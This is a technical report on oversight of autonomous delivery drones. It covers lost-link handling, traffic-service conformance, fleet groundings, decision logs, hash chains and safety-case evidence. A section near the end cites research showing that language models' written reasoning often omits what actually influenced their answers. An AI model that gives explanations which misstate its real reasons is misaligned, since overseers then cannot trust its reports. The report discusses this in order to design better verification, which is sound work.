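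The drone could instead hover while it waits, but this would extend the limit only to 50 seconds. It would then reach the roof with just enough power to land and keep its reserve. If it flies there at once, it will arrive with 50 seconds to spare, which it can use to sound a siren if somebody is on the roof.

A late answer can be worse than none. If a supervisor orders the drone to the meadow at 70 seconds, the drone must reject the order because flying there and landing would take 120 seconds and it has power for only 110.

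With the workloads assumed earlier, the first supervisor has about a 32% chance of still finishing another task after 40 seconds. Bringing in a second supervisor at 20 seconds cuts the chance that neither is free in time to about 13%. This assumes that the two supervisors' workloads are independent, which would not be true in a storm.

All of the drone's timers have to run on board, so that the landing goes ahead in the same way if the link fails while the supervisors are still looking at the camera.

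### When does a weak link become a lost one?

The drone and the ground station each send a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, such as once a second. If the heartbeats stop arriving for longer than a set time, the receiver declares the link lost.

Both ends need a timer because a link can fail in one direction. If only the drone's transmitter fails, the supervisor's screen freezes while the drone still receives every command. The drone can detect this if each heartbeat from the ground station includes the number of the last drone message the station received. That number stops rising when the drone's messages are not getting through.

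If drones responded to a lost link without a delay, they would abandon flights because of gaps too short to matter. A link that works 99% of the time could have one 36-second gap or eighteen two-second gaps per flight hour, so you can't tell from the percentage alone how often a drone would have to act.

If the gaps average two seconds and follow an exponential distribution, in which long gaps are rare, the fleet of twenty has 360 gaps an hour. With a one-second limit, about 218 of these would count as lost links. A 10-second limit reduces that to between two and three an hour, and a 20-second limit to about one every 61 hours.

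With a longer time limit, the drone flies farther before it responds. At 20 m/s, it covers 200 metres in ten seconds. This matters little on a checked route if the drone can avoid other aircraft by itself, since it would have flown those 200 metres anyway. It matters a great deal if a person is steering by hand, because the drone then has only the last stick movement to follow, not a planned route. In that mode, the drone should stop and hold its position within a fraction of a second.

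Real gaps also cluster in particular places. If a hill blocks the signal along 600 metres of a route, every drone flying that stretch at 20 metres per second will lose contact for 30 seconds and exceed a 20-second limit. The operator can move the route or set a longer limit there.

When heartbeats resume, the drone should wait for several seconds of steady contact before it treats the link as restored. Otherwise it could keep turning back and forth at the edge of coverage. Once the link is restored, the drone should report what it is doing and continue until the supervisor gives a new command.

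A rulemaking committee has recommended standard lost-link procedures to the FAA. These would mainly help controllers and other operators predict what a drone will do after it loses its link. There seems to be no published lost-link rate for the large delivery companies, so an operator has to measure the gaps in its own link before it chooses a limit.

### Hold, return, divert, land or terminate

At Nogales, the lost-link procedure told the aircraft to climb when its engine had stopped. A drone should therefore check what else has failed before it chooses an action:

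1. It checks that it can still fly stably and knows its position. Without a reliable position it cannot safely return or divert, so it should usually land near where it is.
2. For each remaining action, it compares the power needed, including wind and landing, with the power left after the reserve.
3. It removes any action that would take it through bad weather, a closed area or a known obstacle.
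4. It chooses the remaining action with the lowest expected harm.
5. It repeats these checks as it flies, because a rising wind can make an action impossible halfway through.

Many drones fly home when they lose the link, but home may be out of reach. Suppose a drone has power for 600 seconds and flies 5 km with a 5 m/s tailwind. The outward flight takes 200 seconds and the delivery 60, which uses 43% of its power and leaves 340 seconds. Flying home against the same wind takes 333 seconds and landing takes 40, so the drone would run out of power before it landed, even if it kept no power in reserve.

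Holding position gives the link time to recover, but it uses power without bringing the drone closer to a landing site. It can also block a route. If drones follow the same corridor 30 seconds apart, four will reach the stationary drone during a two-minute hold, and each will have to go around it or stop as well.

Landing at once saves power but may bring the drone down on people or wires. A damaged Amazon drone managed a contingent landing in Waco, but a camera can miss a thin cable, and schoolchildren may fill a field by noon that was empty at nine. Diverting to a prepared site is usually better if the drone has enough power, but the site may have become unsafe since its last inspection. At Tolleson, a crane went up within about an hour of the morning check.

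Termination makes sense when a drone is out of control or about to leave the area the operator has made safe. A lost link alone does not justify it, and even the loss of satellite navigation probably did not justify it for the Matternet drone in January 2019.

On a short flight along a checked route, it may be best for the drone to carry on as planned, because other operators have already allowed for that route and it ends at a known landing pad. This case is weaker if the flight depends on a person to watch for something the drone cannot detect.

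### How a traffic service marks a stray flight

A drone that diverts or goes silent also affects everyone who planned around it. ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), usually called F3548, specifies how traffic services notify each other when this happens. An operator files a plan as a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time. The service accepts the plan after checking it for conflicts and activates it when the operator is ready to fly.

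The service marks the flight as nonconforming if the drone leaves its blocks or if its position reports stop for longer than a set time. A drone with a failed link can therefore be on its route and still count as nonconforming. Where signals are unreliable, ASTM permits other methods of checking conformance, such as an approved monitor on the drone. The operator may then only have to report when that monitor fails.

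While the flight is nonconforming, the service adds a block of airspace that covers where the drone might go. This block can be small if a gust has pushed the drone off its route. The flight becomes active again once the drone is back on a plan that doesn't conflict with any other.

A flight is contingent when it can no longer keep to its plan. The operator's staff or software can declare a flight contingent immediately, and the service can infer it from equipment data that show a loss of control. As a last resort, a flight becomes contingent automatically when it has been nonconforming for too long. The service then replaces the entire plan with blocks that cover the drone's possible movements.

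Once a flight becomes contingent, it cannot become active again and can only end. If the link then comes back, the drone should therefore complete its diversion and land, even if it has enough power to make the delivery.

The size of the new blocks depends on how predictable the drone is. If a drone has 300 seconds of power left and could fly in any direction at 20 m/s, it might be anywhere within 6 km, an area of about 113 km². If the operator has specified a 5 km route home in a corridor 100 metres wide, the area is only 0.5 km². A fixed lost-link route may not always be the best one for the drone, but it lets far more of the other drones keep flying.

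The traffic service informs other services whose flights conflict with the stray drone or are close to it. They can ask for its position, although this may be unavailable if the link has failed. They must plan new flights around the affected airspace. An operator whose drone is already there must decide for itself whether to change the route, avoid the stray drone in flight or take some other action.

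ASTM (2023) has begun a revision that covers priority and negotiation between operators, which would help if several drones needed the same diversion route at once. In the 2021 edition, if two flights of equal rank would conflict and local rules forbid such conflicts, the first operator to file generally has priority.

The warning may not reach the pilot of a low-flying helicopter. F3548 covers conflicts with crewed aircraft only if somebody has entered the crewed flight as an airspace restriction, and it does not cover drones outside the traffic system. The FAA expects drone operators to exchange information mainly over a data network, not by voice. An operator near an airport should still agree with the control tower whom to phone, because a data message may not appear on the controller's screen.

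Evidence that the services work comes mainly from tests. The FAA tested parts of the standard with six companies, including Wing, from July 2022 to April 2023, according to its *UFT Final Report*. A company that wants approval for conflict detection and conformance monitoring must submit a report from an accepted automated test system, but the FAA does not expect detailed results, according to its *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*.

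An automated test published by InterUSS checks that a service cannot create a new plan directly in the contingent state. Otherwise, an operator could use a contingent plan to claim airspace ahead of others, because such plans may conflict with other flights. Such tests can show that services exchange the right messages, but not that the operators who receive them react in time.

ASTM estimates that coordinating plans before flight makes collisions between participating drones roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate depends heavily on how often drones leave their plans. If one of the drones was off its plan in 1% of encounters, and coordination gave no protection in those cases, the improvement could not exceed a factor of 100. Lost links that take drones off their plans therefore weaken the safety argument for every operator in the area.

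### When the whole fleet has the same problem

If a mobile network fails, all twenty drones may lose their links together. Returning home is a reasonable choice for one drone, but twenty drones that return at once may not all be able to land. If the nest can land k drones at a time, each landing takes t seconds, and each drone arrives with enough spare power to hover or land for R seconds, then

number that can land = k × (R/t, rounded down).

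If each drone in a fleet of 20 has 300 seconds of spare power and takes 40 seconds to land, a nest that lands one at a time can take seven, and the other thirteen would run out of power. A nest that lands three at a time could take 21, enough for the whole fleet. The operator should never have more drones in the air than the nest can land before their spare power runs out, unless the extra drones can reach another site.

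Nobody on the ground can direct the queue while the links are down, so each drone needs a landing slot, a holding height or an alternative site before it takes off. It may also be better for drones to finish their planned routes instead of all turning back, because the planning software has already spaced out their arrivals.

A second mobile network helps only if it does not share the first one's masts, cables or power supply. Mobile coverage for drones is still being studied. According to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones While Clearing The Airspace* (2026), the US communications regulator has issued a waiver, valid until October 2029, for nationwide tests of mobile networks for drone safety. The tests could run until then, so an operator should measure the signal at flying height on its own routes rather than wait for the results.

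A failed traffic service is easier to handle before takeoff than after. Under F3548, an operator cannot activate a plan while the service that manages it is down, so new flights stay on the ground. Drones already in the air should keep to their accepted plans where they can, because nobody can check a new route for conflicts. The directory that services use to find one another has several synchronised copies, so a service can switch to another if one fails.

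A service that keeps sending old data is more dangerous than one that stops. If a weather service repeats a calm reading from an hour ago, the operator's software may launch drones into a gale. Every report therefore needs to include the time of measurement, and the software should treat an old report as missing.

Operators can limit the damage from a faulty update through staged release, which means installing it on a few drones first. If five of the twenty receive a new version and it fails, the other fifteen can keep flying. The operator should install updates only while a drone is on the ground and keep the previous version ready. An update to central planning software would otherwise affect every drone at once, so the operator can start with one nest or a few routes.

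Staged release is good at finding frequent faults. If five drones each fly eight hours a day, a fault that occurs once in ten flight hours will very probably appear on the first day. But for a fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours, the same drones would have to fly for 75 days, or about 3,000 hours in total, to have a 95% chance of revealing it. A company that updates its software every month would have released two more versions by then.

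Flight hours are also a poor measure if the fault occurs only in particular conditions. If rain did trigger the Pendleton shutdowns, five drones could have flown the same update for a dry month without shutting down. The trial should include the conditions most likely to affect whatever the update changed.

### Stopping launches and lifting a grounding

Stopping launches is the closest option to a safe default, because a drone on the ground cannot crash into anyone. But stopping launches can still do harm if the cargo is urgent, such as the blood samples Matternet carried in Zurich. Recalling drones already in flight is riskier. At Pendleton, an order to land might have triggered the same shutdown in another drone.

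One unexplained loss should be enough to stop launches along that route. If each drone fails once in 1,000 flight hours, the fleet of twenty will have about one failure every 50 hours, and the operator can tolerate closing one route that often.

The whole fleet should stop after two similar failures within ten minutes. With the same failure rate, two independent failures would fall that close together only about once in 16,000 hours of fleet operation, so a shared cause is much more likely. The crashes at Pendleton and Tolleson would each have triggered this rule, but only after both drones were lost.

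Anyone on shift should be able to stop launches, since a mistaken stop usually means some missed deliveries. A mistaken restart can cause another crash, so only a named person who is not responsible for delivery targets, such as a safety manager, should have the authority to restart. If a regulator ordered the grounding or must approve the repair, it also has to agree to the restart.

Before lifting the grounding, that person should know the cause and have evidence that the repair works in the conditions that triggered the fault. A few drones should then fly before the rest of the fleet. If the cause is still uncertain, the operator may be able to avoid flying in the suspected conditions, but this works only if the suspicion is right.

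Amazon took about three months to resume deliveries after the altitude-sensing problem, but planned to resume them a day after the Tolleson collisions. A quick restart is easier to defend when the obstacle is as obvious as a crane, but the reason two drones had failed to avoid it was still unresolved.

Under Part 108, the FAA would hold the operator liable for an unsafe outcome, though individuals would remain accountable for their own actions. A company therefore could not avoid liability by letting whoever was on shift decide whether to restart.

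## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

The person who decides whether to lift a grounding needs to know why a drone acted as it did. Telemetry, the stream of measurements from a flight, may show that a drone turned left but not whether it was avoiding a helicopter, following its supervisor's command or correcting a position error that didn't exist. An investigator also needs a record of the decision event behind the turn, including the software's estimate of the situation, the options it compared and whose command was in force.

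Telemetry is sometimes enough to reconstruct a decision. *Data Comets* (2020), a paper about a tool for viewing drone logs, discusses a forum post from a user whose drone landed as soon as it lost its radio control signal instead of finishing its mission. The log showed when the signal disappeared and that the drone had no mission commands to follow. Anyone who knew that the autopilot lands in this state could explain what happened.

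*From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a fault that is much harder to see in telemetry. A simulated drone flying at 2 m/s was ordered to slow to 15 cm/s for filming, and then rejected every order to speed up again. Its speed controller worked correctly and held it at 15 cm/s. The fault was in a check meant to reject any requested speed below 20 cm/s. The check compared the minimum with the drone's current speed instead of the requested speed, so it accepted the 15 cm/s order and rejected every order after it. A decision event reading "requested 200, compared 15 with minimum 20, rejected" would have led an engineer almost straight to the bug. The flight records on the FAA's proposed list would not include that comparison.

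### A record of one diversion

The table shows what the drone with the failing battery might record when it diverts to the depot roof. Details not given earlier are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity | Drone 14, flight 3, record 87 |
| Time | 14:02:07.310 UTC, accurate to within 0.02 s; 1,204.118 s since the drone started up |
| Trigger | Battery cell 3 is below its voltage limit |
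| Versions | Flight software 8.2, battery model 3.1, landing-site map of 2 December |
| Inputs | 180 s of power left; position and wind; a reference to the stored sensor data for the previous minute |
| Confidence | Power estimate good to within 15 s; no current information on whether the roof is empty |
| Active limits | Keep 30 s of power in reserve; stay inside the contingency volume |
| Options | Roof: 100 s to fly there and land, chosen. Meadow: 60 s, ranked second because the public can reach it. Home: 290 s, rejected as out of reach |
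| Authority | The drone, under its contingency rules; a supervisor may choose the meadow during the next 45 s |
| Monitor verdict | The boundary monitor allows the route to the roof |
| Command | Fly to the roof; the flight controller accepts after 0.04 s |
| Messages | "Is anyone on the roof?" First supervisor: on screen after 0.6 s, never opened. Second supervisor: on screen after 20.5 s, opened after 33 s, not answered |
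| Result | Landed on the empty roof after 100 s with 80 s of power left |

The drone should save everything up to and including the command immediately, in case it crashes. It can add the messages and the result in later records that point back to record 87. The sample drone log in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) links its entries similarly, giving each one a parent message.

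The record includes the rejected options because they help locate a mistake. If someone later asks why the drone didn't use the meadow, they can see that the software considered it and ranked it second. If the meadow were missing from the list, the fault would more likely be in the map.

Each message needs several timestamps because a request can go unanswered for different reasons. It may never have reached the ground station, or it may have appeared on a screen that nobody was looking at. In the example, the second supervisor opened the request and still didn't reply. The log cannot show whether that person was studying the roof camera or had misunderstood the question. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* likewise says that no technical log can capture a pilot's intentions. An investigator has to ask the pilot and accept that she may lie. A log of commands can still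 establish a lot, including whether the pilot commanded a turn. The paper compares two logs of a drone that strayed into restricted airspace. In one, the pilot commands a left turn, and in the other, the drone goes left without any command.

The record should name the version of every service that contributed to the decision, including services on remote servers, whose versions are easy to overlook. Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, list "controller-version drift" among the risks of such systems, along with unclear responsibility when a remote service affects a physical machine. Two drones that take off an hour apart may use different versions of the same weather or routing service, even if nothing on board has changed.

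A good way to test the record is to replay the decision. Engineers load the saved inputs into the same software version and check that it chooses the roof again. They can then change one input at a time. If the software still diverts when the battery reading is changed to a healthy level, the battery was not the cause, even if the trigger field lists it. Replay works only if the record contains everything the software used to make the decision, including any random numbers.

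### Saving the minute before the trigger

The drone should log a decision event whenever it changes its route or authority mode, requests human help, or accepts or rejects a command, and whenever a safety monitor blocks a command. It should also log one when it detects a possible hazard and decides not to act, since a wrongly dismissed obstacle would otherwise go unrecorded.

But a drone cannot log something it did not detect. If the drones at Tolleson failed to detect the crane, their software had no decision to log, and an investigator would need the raw camera and sensor data. These data are too large to keep forever, so they are usually held in a ring buffer, a fixed amount of storage in which new data continually overwrite the oldest. After a trigger, the drone preserves what is in the buffer and keeps recording for a while. Some triggers should not depend on the software's interpretation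 of the situation, such as a hard jolt, a sudden loss of height or a supervisor pressing "save".

The drone should write the buffer to permanent storage from the start. One minute of video at 5 Mbit/s is 37.5 MB. If the drone kept it in temporary memory and copied it to a card at 10 MB/s after a trigger, the copy would take 3.75 seconds, slightly longer than the fall from 217 feet at Pendleton. Writing continuously to the card is safer because, after a trigger, the drone only has to mark the last minute as protected from overwriting.

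Even a minute of records may be too short. In another simulated accident from Kim and colleagues, the operator raised a control setting to compensate for a package's weight. The drone flew straight without trouble but lost control after a scheduled turn. The first visible deviation came 9,329 control cycles after the change, which is at least 23 seconds at the controller's top rate of 400 cycles per second. It could have come much later if the straight stretch had been longer. Records of changes to settings, software and maps should therefore be kept permanently, even if nothing unusual happens in the next minute.

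### Which clock was right?

Suppose a supervisor orders a drone to hold, and half a second later the drone starts to descend. If the ground station's clock is two seconds fast, the combined log will show the descent first and the order 1.5 seconds later. An investigator could wrongly conclude that the supervisor was reacting to the descent, when the order may have caused it.

The drone can measure the difference between the clocks by exchanging messages. It sends a message at t₁ by its own clock. The ground station receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃ by the station's clock, and the reply reaches the drone at t₄. The station's clock is then ahead of the drone's by approximately

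offset = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2,

and the error is at most half the time the two messages spent in transit. If the four times are 100.000, 102.300, 102.310 and 100.410 seconds, the offset is 2.1 seconds. The messages spent 0.4 seconds in transit, so the offset could be wrong by up to 0.2 seconds. That would be good enough for the hold order, but not for deciding which of two events 50 milliseconds apart came first.

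The drone should repeat the measurement during the flight, because clocks drift. A clock that gains 20 microseconds per second will be 72 milliseconds ahead after an hour. Satellite navigation provides very accurate time, but it may fail on the very flights that need investigating. The sample record therefore also includes the seconds since the drone started up, from a counter that nobody adjusts. The same applies to traffic and weather services, and for a remote service it helps to log the delay at each stage. Ali and colleagues divide this delay into sensing, transmission in each direction, queueing, computation and the machine's response.

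Numbering the records gives some protection against a wrong timestamp. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), a draft standard for robot recorders, includes a sample log in which a "Run" command has the same time, to the tenth of a second, as a "Halt" command eight records earlier. This is presumably a copying mistake, but a reader can still tell that "Run" came later because the records around it are in order.

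### How much storage does this take?

Decision events take up far less space than video. The table uses assumed rates of 200 events an hour at 2 kB each for decisions and 5 Mbit/s for video. Kim and colleagues measured the other two rates on a real quadrotor running ArduPilot, a popular open-source autopilot. Their program log records which parts of the flight software ran.

| Type of record | One drone for one hour | Twenty drones for eight hours |
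|---|---|---|
| Decision events | 0.4 MB | 64 MB |
| Ordinary flight log | 55 MB | 8.9 GB |
| Program log | 2.6 GB | 413 GB |
| Video | 2.25 GB | 360 GB |

An operator could store three years of decision events from the whole fleet, flying every day, in about 70 GB. Video from one drone would fill the same space in 31 hours. Storage is therefore not a good reason to leave these events out. The main burden is the engineering work of deciding what each event should contain and keeping it correct as the software changes.

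### What survives a crash or a lost link

Pixhawk flight controllers, which many drones use, store their logs on a removable microSD card because the logs are too large for the controller's internal memory, according to *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (2023). The card from the Zurich crash was readable, but investigators can read a card only if they recover it from the drone. *Quantitative Data Analysis* (2023) reviews drone flights after Hurricane Ian in Florida and describes one case where the data was recovered and one where it was not. In the first, a drone hit an obstacle inside a building and came back with its data and only minor damage. In the second, a drone lost power while mapping Fort Myers Beach, and its crew could not recover the drone or the data from that mission.

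The drone should therefore also send its most important records to the ground as it flies. Over a poor link of 0.1 Mbit/s, a 2 kB decision event takes 0.16 seconds to send, while one second of video takes 50 seconds. If the link drops, the drone can store its events and send them in order when contact returns. The ground station can identify missing events from gaps in their numbering.

In *FIRA*, Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues study drones whose AI models keep learning during a flight. After a crash, the operator may have only the takeoff version of the model, not the version that made the last decisions. FIRA sends back the parts of the model that contribute most to its outputs, together with readings from other software modules. It prioritizes readings that are changing quickly and modules with many connections. The most connected module gets a weight of 1, while the battery module, with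 two connections, gets about 0.02. A delivery company should choose its own weights, because a battery reading can matter a great deal even if few modules use it.

FIRA correctly identified the model as the cause of 46 out of 48 simulated crashes. Sending 5% of the neuron groups was enough to detect tampering. But a tampered model caused all 48 crashes, so the result doesn't show how often FIRA would wrongly identify a healthy model as the cause. The method also assumes a secure link, so it would not help much if an attacker had jammed the connection.

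### How would anyone know if the log had changed?

An operator whose drone has crashed has an obvious motive to edit the log, and so may an employee who made a mistake. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A cryptographic hash function H turns any amount of data into a short code, typically 32 bytes long. Changing even one character gives a completely different code, and nobody can in practice construct another record with the same code. For each record r(i), the drone computes

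h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i)).

Each code therefore depends on all the records before it. If someone alters record 50 in a chain of 200, h(50) no longer matches, and neither does any later code.

This alone doesn't stop a person who controls the whole file, because they can alter record 50 and recompute the codes that depend on it. It also doesn't reveal records missing from the end. If someone deletes the last 20 records, the remaining 180 still form a valid chain. An outside party, such as an auditor, could detect both kinds of tampering if the drone sent it the latest code once a minute, and it would learn nothing about the flight from those 32 bytes. Tampering would then go undetected only in records written since the last code was sent, which would be three or four at 200 records an hour.

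A hash chain also can't show that a record was true when the drone wrote it. At Pendleton, it would have preserved the false lidar reading, which is what investigators want. Faulty or malicious software that logs one reason and acts on another is more dangerous, because the chain protects that record equally well. The only way to check whether a record is true is to compare it with an independent source, such as the ground station's copy or a neighbour's video.

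### What do existing recorders keep?

Aviation has used flight data recorders since 1958, and those on modern aircraft record more than 1,000 parameters. They typically keep the last 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's event data recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, publishes ED-112A for crash-protected recorders and ED-155 for lighter recording systems. Standards like these are most useful to a drone company as a guide to protecting the data. They are less useful as a guide to recording how software evaluated alternatives, because they were developed around aircraft with pilots on board.

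Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots in 2017, and a 2022 draft standard sets out its contents. The box stores one record about the robot and the person responsible for it, one about the contents of the log, and as many records of the robot's operation as will fit. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that a fault in the recorder cannot affect the robot. Under the draft, the recorder stores a code for each decision, with room for a reason, and records the robot's clock time separately from its own.

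The draft has three weaknesses for a drone. The decision field is optional, so a recorder could comply without logging any decisions. The suggested interval for motor and sensor readings is two seconds, so the whole fall at Pendleton would have produced only one or two records. And the draft calls for a non-cryptographic checksum, which can catch accidental damage but not deliberate editing. It also specifies a 64-bit checksum but leaves room for only 32 bits. These gaps are reasonable in a first draft written for slow indoor robots and circulated for comment, but a drone company should not copy it unchanged.

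| Format or standard | What it offers | What a drone operator would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| PX4 flight log | Sensor readings, vehicle status and control inputs | Rejected options, messages to supervisors and crash protection |
| EUROCAE recorder standards | Requirements for recorders on aircraft | Records of how software made its decisions |
| Ethical black box (draft) | Decision codes, optional reasons and two clocks | Compulsory decision events, faster sampling and a hash chain |
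| IEEE 7001 | Levels of transparency for groups such as users and accident investigators | An actual data format |

### Do better logs help investigators find the cause?

Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tested a black box by staging an accident. Volunteers acted out a fight between two warehouse workers, one wearing a powered suit that helps with lifting. The worker in the suit then went back to work and collapsed under a box. Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed everyone and examined the suit's log, which contained 12 values per second.

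The investigators correctly found that the suit had lost power, because all the values fell to zero at the moment of the accident. They could not establish whether the man had pushed his colleague during the fight. The log showed no arm movement by the suit, but a fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors. A drone could avoid this problem by not taking off unless its recorder is receiving every channel.

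The paper goes too far in calling the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss, because a broken recorder could also have produced them, as came out in the discussion afterwards. The log should therefore include a regular "powered up and working" entry. The investigators also found the data hard to read. They wished they had looked at the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions, but warned that a log can mislead because it is persuasive but incomplete. This was one staged accident with two investigators, so it is more useful for practical lessons like these than as a measure of how well black boxes work.

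Kim and colleagues measured how far a better log narrows the search for the bug behind an accident. They recreated ten accidents in a simulator, using real bugs from ArduPilot. With the ordinary log, an engineer would have had to search between 4,084 and 5,425 basic blocks, which are short runs of instructions with no branches. With their program log and a model of how the drone's controls depend on one another, the engineer would have had to search between 7 and 50 blocks, which always included the bug. The extra logging slowed the software, but no task missed its deadline on the real quadrotor.

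That is a large improvement, but it is measured in blocks of code rather than hours of work. The researchers also chose the kind of bugs their method is designed to find, and assumed that the whole log would survive the crash. The method would not help with a faulty sensor, because the program would be working correctly on bad data.

Reconstructing a decision also depends on the reader's skill. *RESAM* (2022) reports that drone pilots often struggle with logs that cover thousands of settings and sensor readings, and post the logs on forums, where experts can often identify the cause quickly. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) tested an automated log analyser on 50 logs, half of which contained a confirmed fault. When given a specific hypothesis about what went wrong, it found 19 of the 25 faults and wrongly flagged 3 normal flights. Without a hypothesis, it found 18 faults and wrongly flagged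 11 normal flights. The hypotheses came from the same system that had originally found the faults, so a human investigator's first guess may not help as much.

### Why a language model's reason is not enough

A language model that helps to choose a landing site can also write a fluent explanation, such as "I chose the roof because there were people in the meadow". This explanation is another output of the model, not a measurement of what happened inside it, so a log that records it as the reason for the decision may be wrong. The model may have selected the roof because the roof came first in the list, and then produced the explanation that best fitted the picture.

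In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they slipped hints into questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but an operator would have to test its own model on its own decisions before relying on the model's written reasoning.

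The replay test works here as well. Engineers can remove the people from the picture of the meadow and run the model again, say 20 times, because its answers can vary from run to run. If it still chooses the roof every time, the presence of people did not determine the choice. They can then change the order of the list and repeat the test. For this, the log has to include the exact model version, the full instructions, the pictures, the settings and the output. If an outside company runs the model and later withdraws that version, nobody can repeat the test, which is a good reason to run it soon after an incident or to use a model that the operator can store.

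The written reason is still worth keeping, because the supervisor saw it and it may explain why they agreed. The log should label it as text from the model and store it separately from the inputs, scores and limits. A language model can also help people read a long log, provided each statement in its summary links to the records behind it.

### Who may read the log?

A complete log can also reveal details of people's lives, including who ordered a package, when they were at home, what was in their neighbour's garden and how quickly each supervisor responded at night. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) said that researchers still had to work out what a robot's black box should record, how often, over what period and how to protect privacy. The 2022 draft standard answers some of these questions, but it allows logs to include camera images and sound without setting rules on who may access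 them.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between real-time oversight, improving a system and enforcing rules. This division, with accident investigators added, is a sensible basis for deciding who can access the records.

| Reader | What they need | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Remote supervisor | The current state and open requests of their own drones | Customers' names and old video |
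| Engineers | Decision events and sensor data from many flights | The names of customers and supervisors |
| Safety manager or auditor | Exceedances, overrides and response times | Video that is unrelated to an event |
| Accident investigator | Everything about the flight, and the means to decode it | Other customers' flights |

The log should also record who has read it. Managers should be careful about using the log to rank supervisors by speed, because people who know they are being timed may answer before they have looked at the evidence.

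Different data should be kept for different periods. Keeping decision events for three years would match the European minimum for basic flight records and help engineers trace faults that take a long time to appear. An operator could delete ordinary video after 30 days. But a European operator may have up to three months to finish analysing a reported occurrence, so filing a report should automatically block deletion of the related video. Deleting a video need not break the hash chain if the chain contains only the video's hash.

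Encryption stops outsiders from reading a lost memory card, but it can also stop investigators. *A Comprehensive Forensic Framework for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Investigations* lists encrypted data and proprietary file formats among the obstacles to examining modern consumer drones. If only the manufacturer can decode a log, investigators must rely on a company whose product may be at fault. The operator should therefore give the keys and a description of the log format to an independent party before the first flight.

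## How should behaviour outside the expected limits change the safety case?

The claims in a safety case cover every flight, including future ones, so using a log to explain one diversion is not enough to show whether they still hold. When a drone exceeds an expected limit, the operator has to work out which claim the event contradicts and whether one event is enough to reject it. SORA, the European risk method, helps because each of its boundaries depends on different assumptions.

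### What does crossing a boundary show?

When operators draw the flight geography, they allow for errors in navigation, in the map and in how closely the drone holds its path, according to workshop slides from EASA. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, also includes delays. The contingency volume covers the distance the drone flies while it or its supervisor reacts and carries out a contingency action. The ground risk buffer allows for the drone's fall, and a common rule of thumb makes it at least as wide as the drone's height above the ground.

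A drone flying at 20 m/s at a height of 60 metres needs a contingency volume 90 metres wide if it reacts within 2 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s². The rule of thumb gives a 60-metre buffer beyond that. But if the motors stop at the outer edge of the contingency volume while the drone is still at full speed, it falls for 3.5 seconds and travels 70 metres horizontally, ignoring air resistance. An operator that flies fast should calculate how far the drone would travel as it falls rather than rely on the rule.

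SORA ties these spaces to a maximum rate of losing control. It assigns each operation a level from I to VI, called the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level). EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) sets the limit at 10^(−SAIL) losses of control per flight hour, and the chance of reaching the area beyond the buffer should be ten times lower.

| Crossing | State of the operation | Limit at SAIL III | What it puts in doubt |
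|---|---|---|---|
| Into the contingency volume | Abnormal but in control | None | The allowance for wind, navigation and map errors |
| Out of the contingency volume | Loss of control | 1 per 1,000 hours | The contingency action, or the time allowed for it |
| Beyond the ground risk buffer | Fly-away | 1 per 10,000 hours | The systems that should have ended the flight |

Checking only a drone's position misses some of the worst events. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) also counts it as a loss of control when a drone crashes because its pilot cannot control it, or when it unexpectedly terminates its flight, even if it comes down inside the planned area. A safe contingency landing does not count.

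The limits also show how much one event matters. An operation exactly at the SAIL III limit would lose control about twice in 2,000 hours, so one loss in that time is no reason to reject the claim. A fly-away in the first 100 hours is stronger evidence against the claim, because an operation that met the fly-away limit would have at most a 1% chance of one.

### One drift, four possible findings

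Suppose a drone drifts 8 metres outside its flight geography. The safety case covers winds up to 12 m/s and assumes the drone never strays more than 5 metres in those winds. The drift could lead to any of four findings.

| Finding | What the records show | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| The environment left the envelope | The wind was 15 m/s | Forecasts and launch rules |
| The aircraft left the envelope | The wind was 9 m/s, but a worn motor was too weak to hold the route | Maintenance or design |
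| The monitor failed to notice | The drone logged the drift but raised no alert | The monitor, and every earlier count that relied on it |
| The envelope was wrong | The wind was 9 m/s and everything worked, but the drone needs 8 metres in that wind | The boundary, and the estimate of how many people are below |

More than one finding can apply at once. At Tolleson, the crane put the surroundings outside the envelope, the drones may not have detected the crane, and the envelope arguably should not have been based on a morning scan.

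A failed monitor damages the safety case most, because it weakens the evidence from flights that seemed normal. Under SORA's robustness rating, an operator can then lose credit for a measure that works as well as before. A finding that the envelope was wrong needs the most scrutiny, because it is the most convenient result for the operator, who can correct a boundary on paper without repairing anything.

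Some failures occur within the expected limits, such as the safe but mistaken search plans that Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues tried to detect. Counting exceedances will not reveal these failures, so the operator also has to check whether flights achieved their purpose.

### Three million hours without an accident

If accidents happen independently at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of none in n hours is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n hours with no accident, the operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that

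r < 3/n.

To show an accident rate below one per million hours, a fleet has to fly 3 million hours without an accident. The twenty delivery drones, each flying eight hours a day, would need 51 years. Amazon, with nearly 6,000 flights a day, would need about five and a half years if each flight lasted 15 minutes. One accident raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

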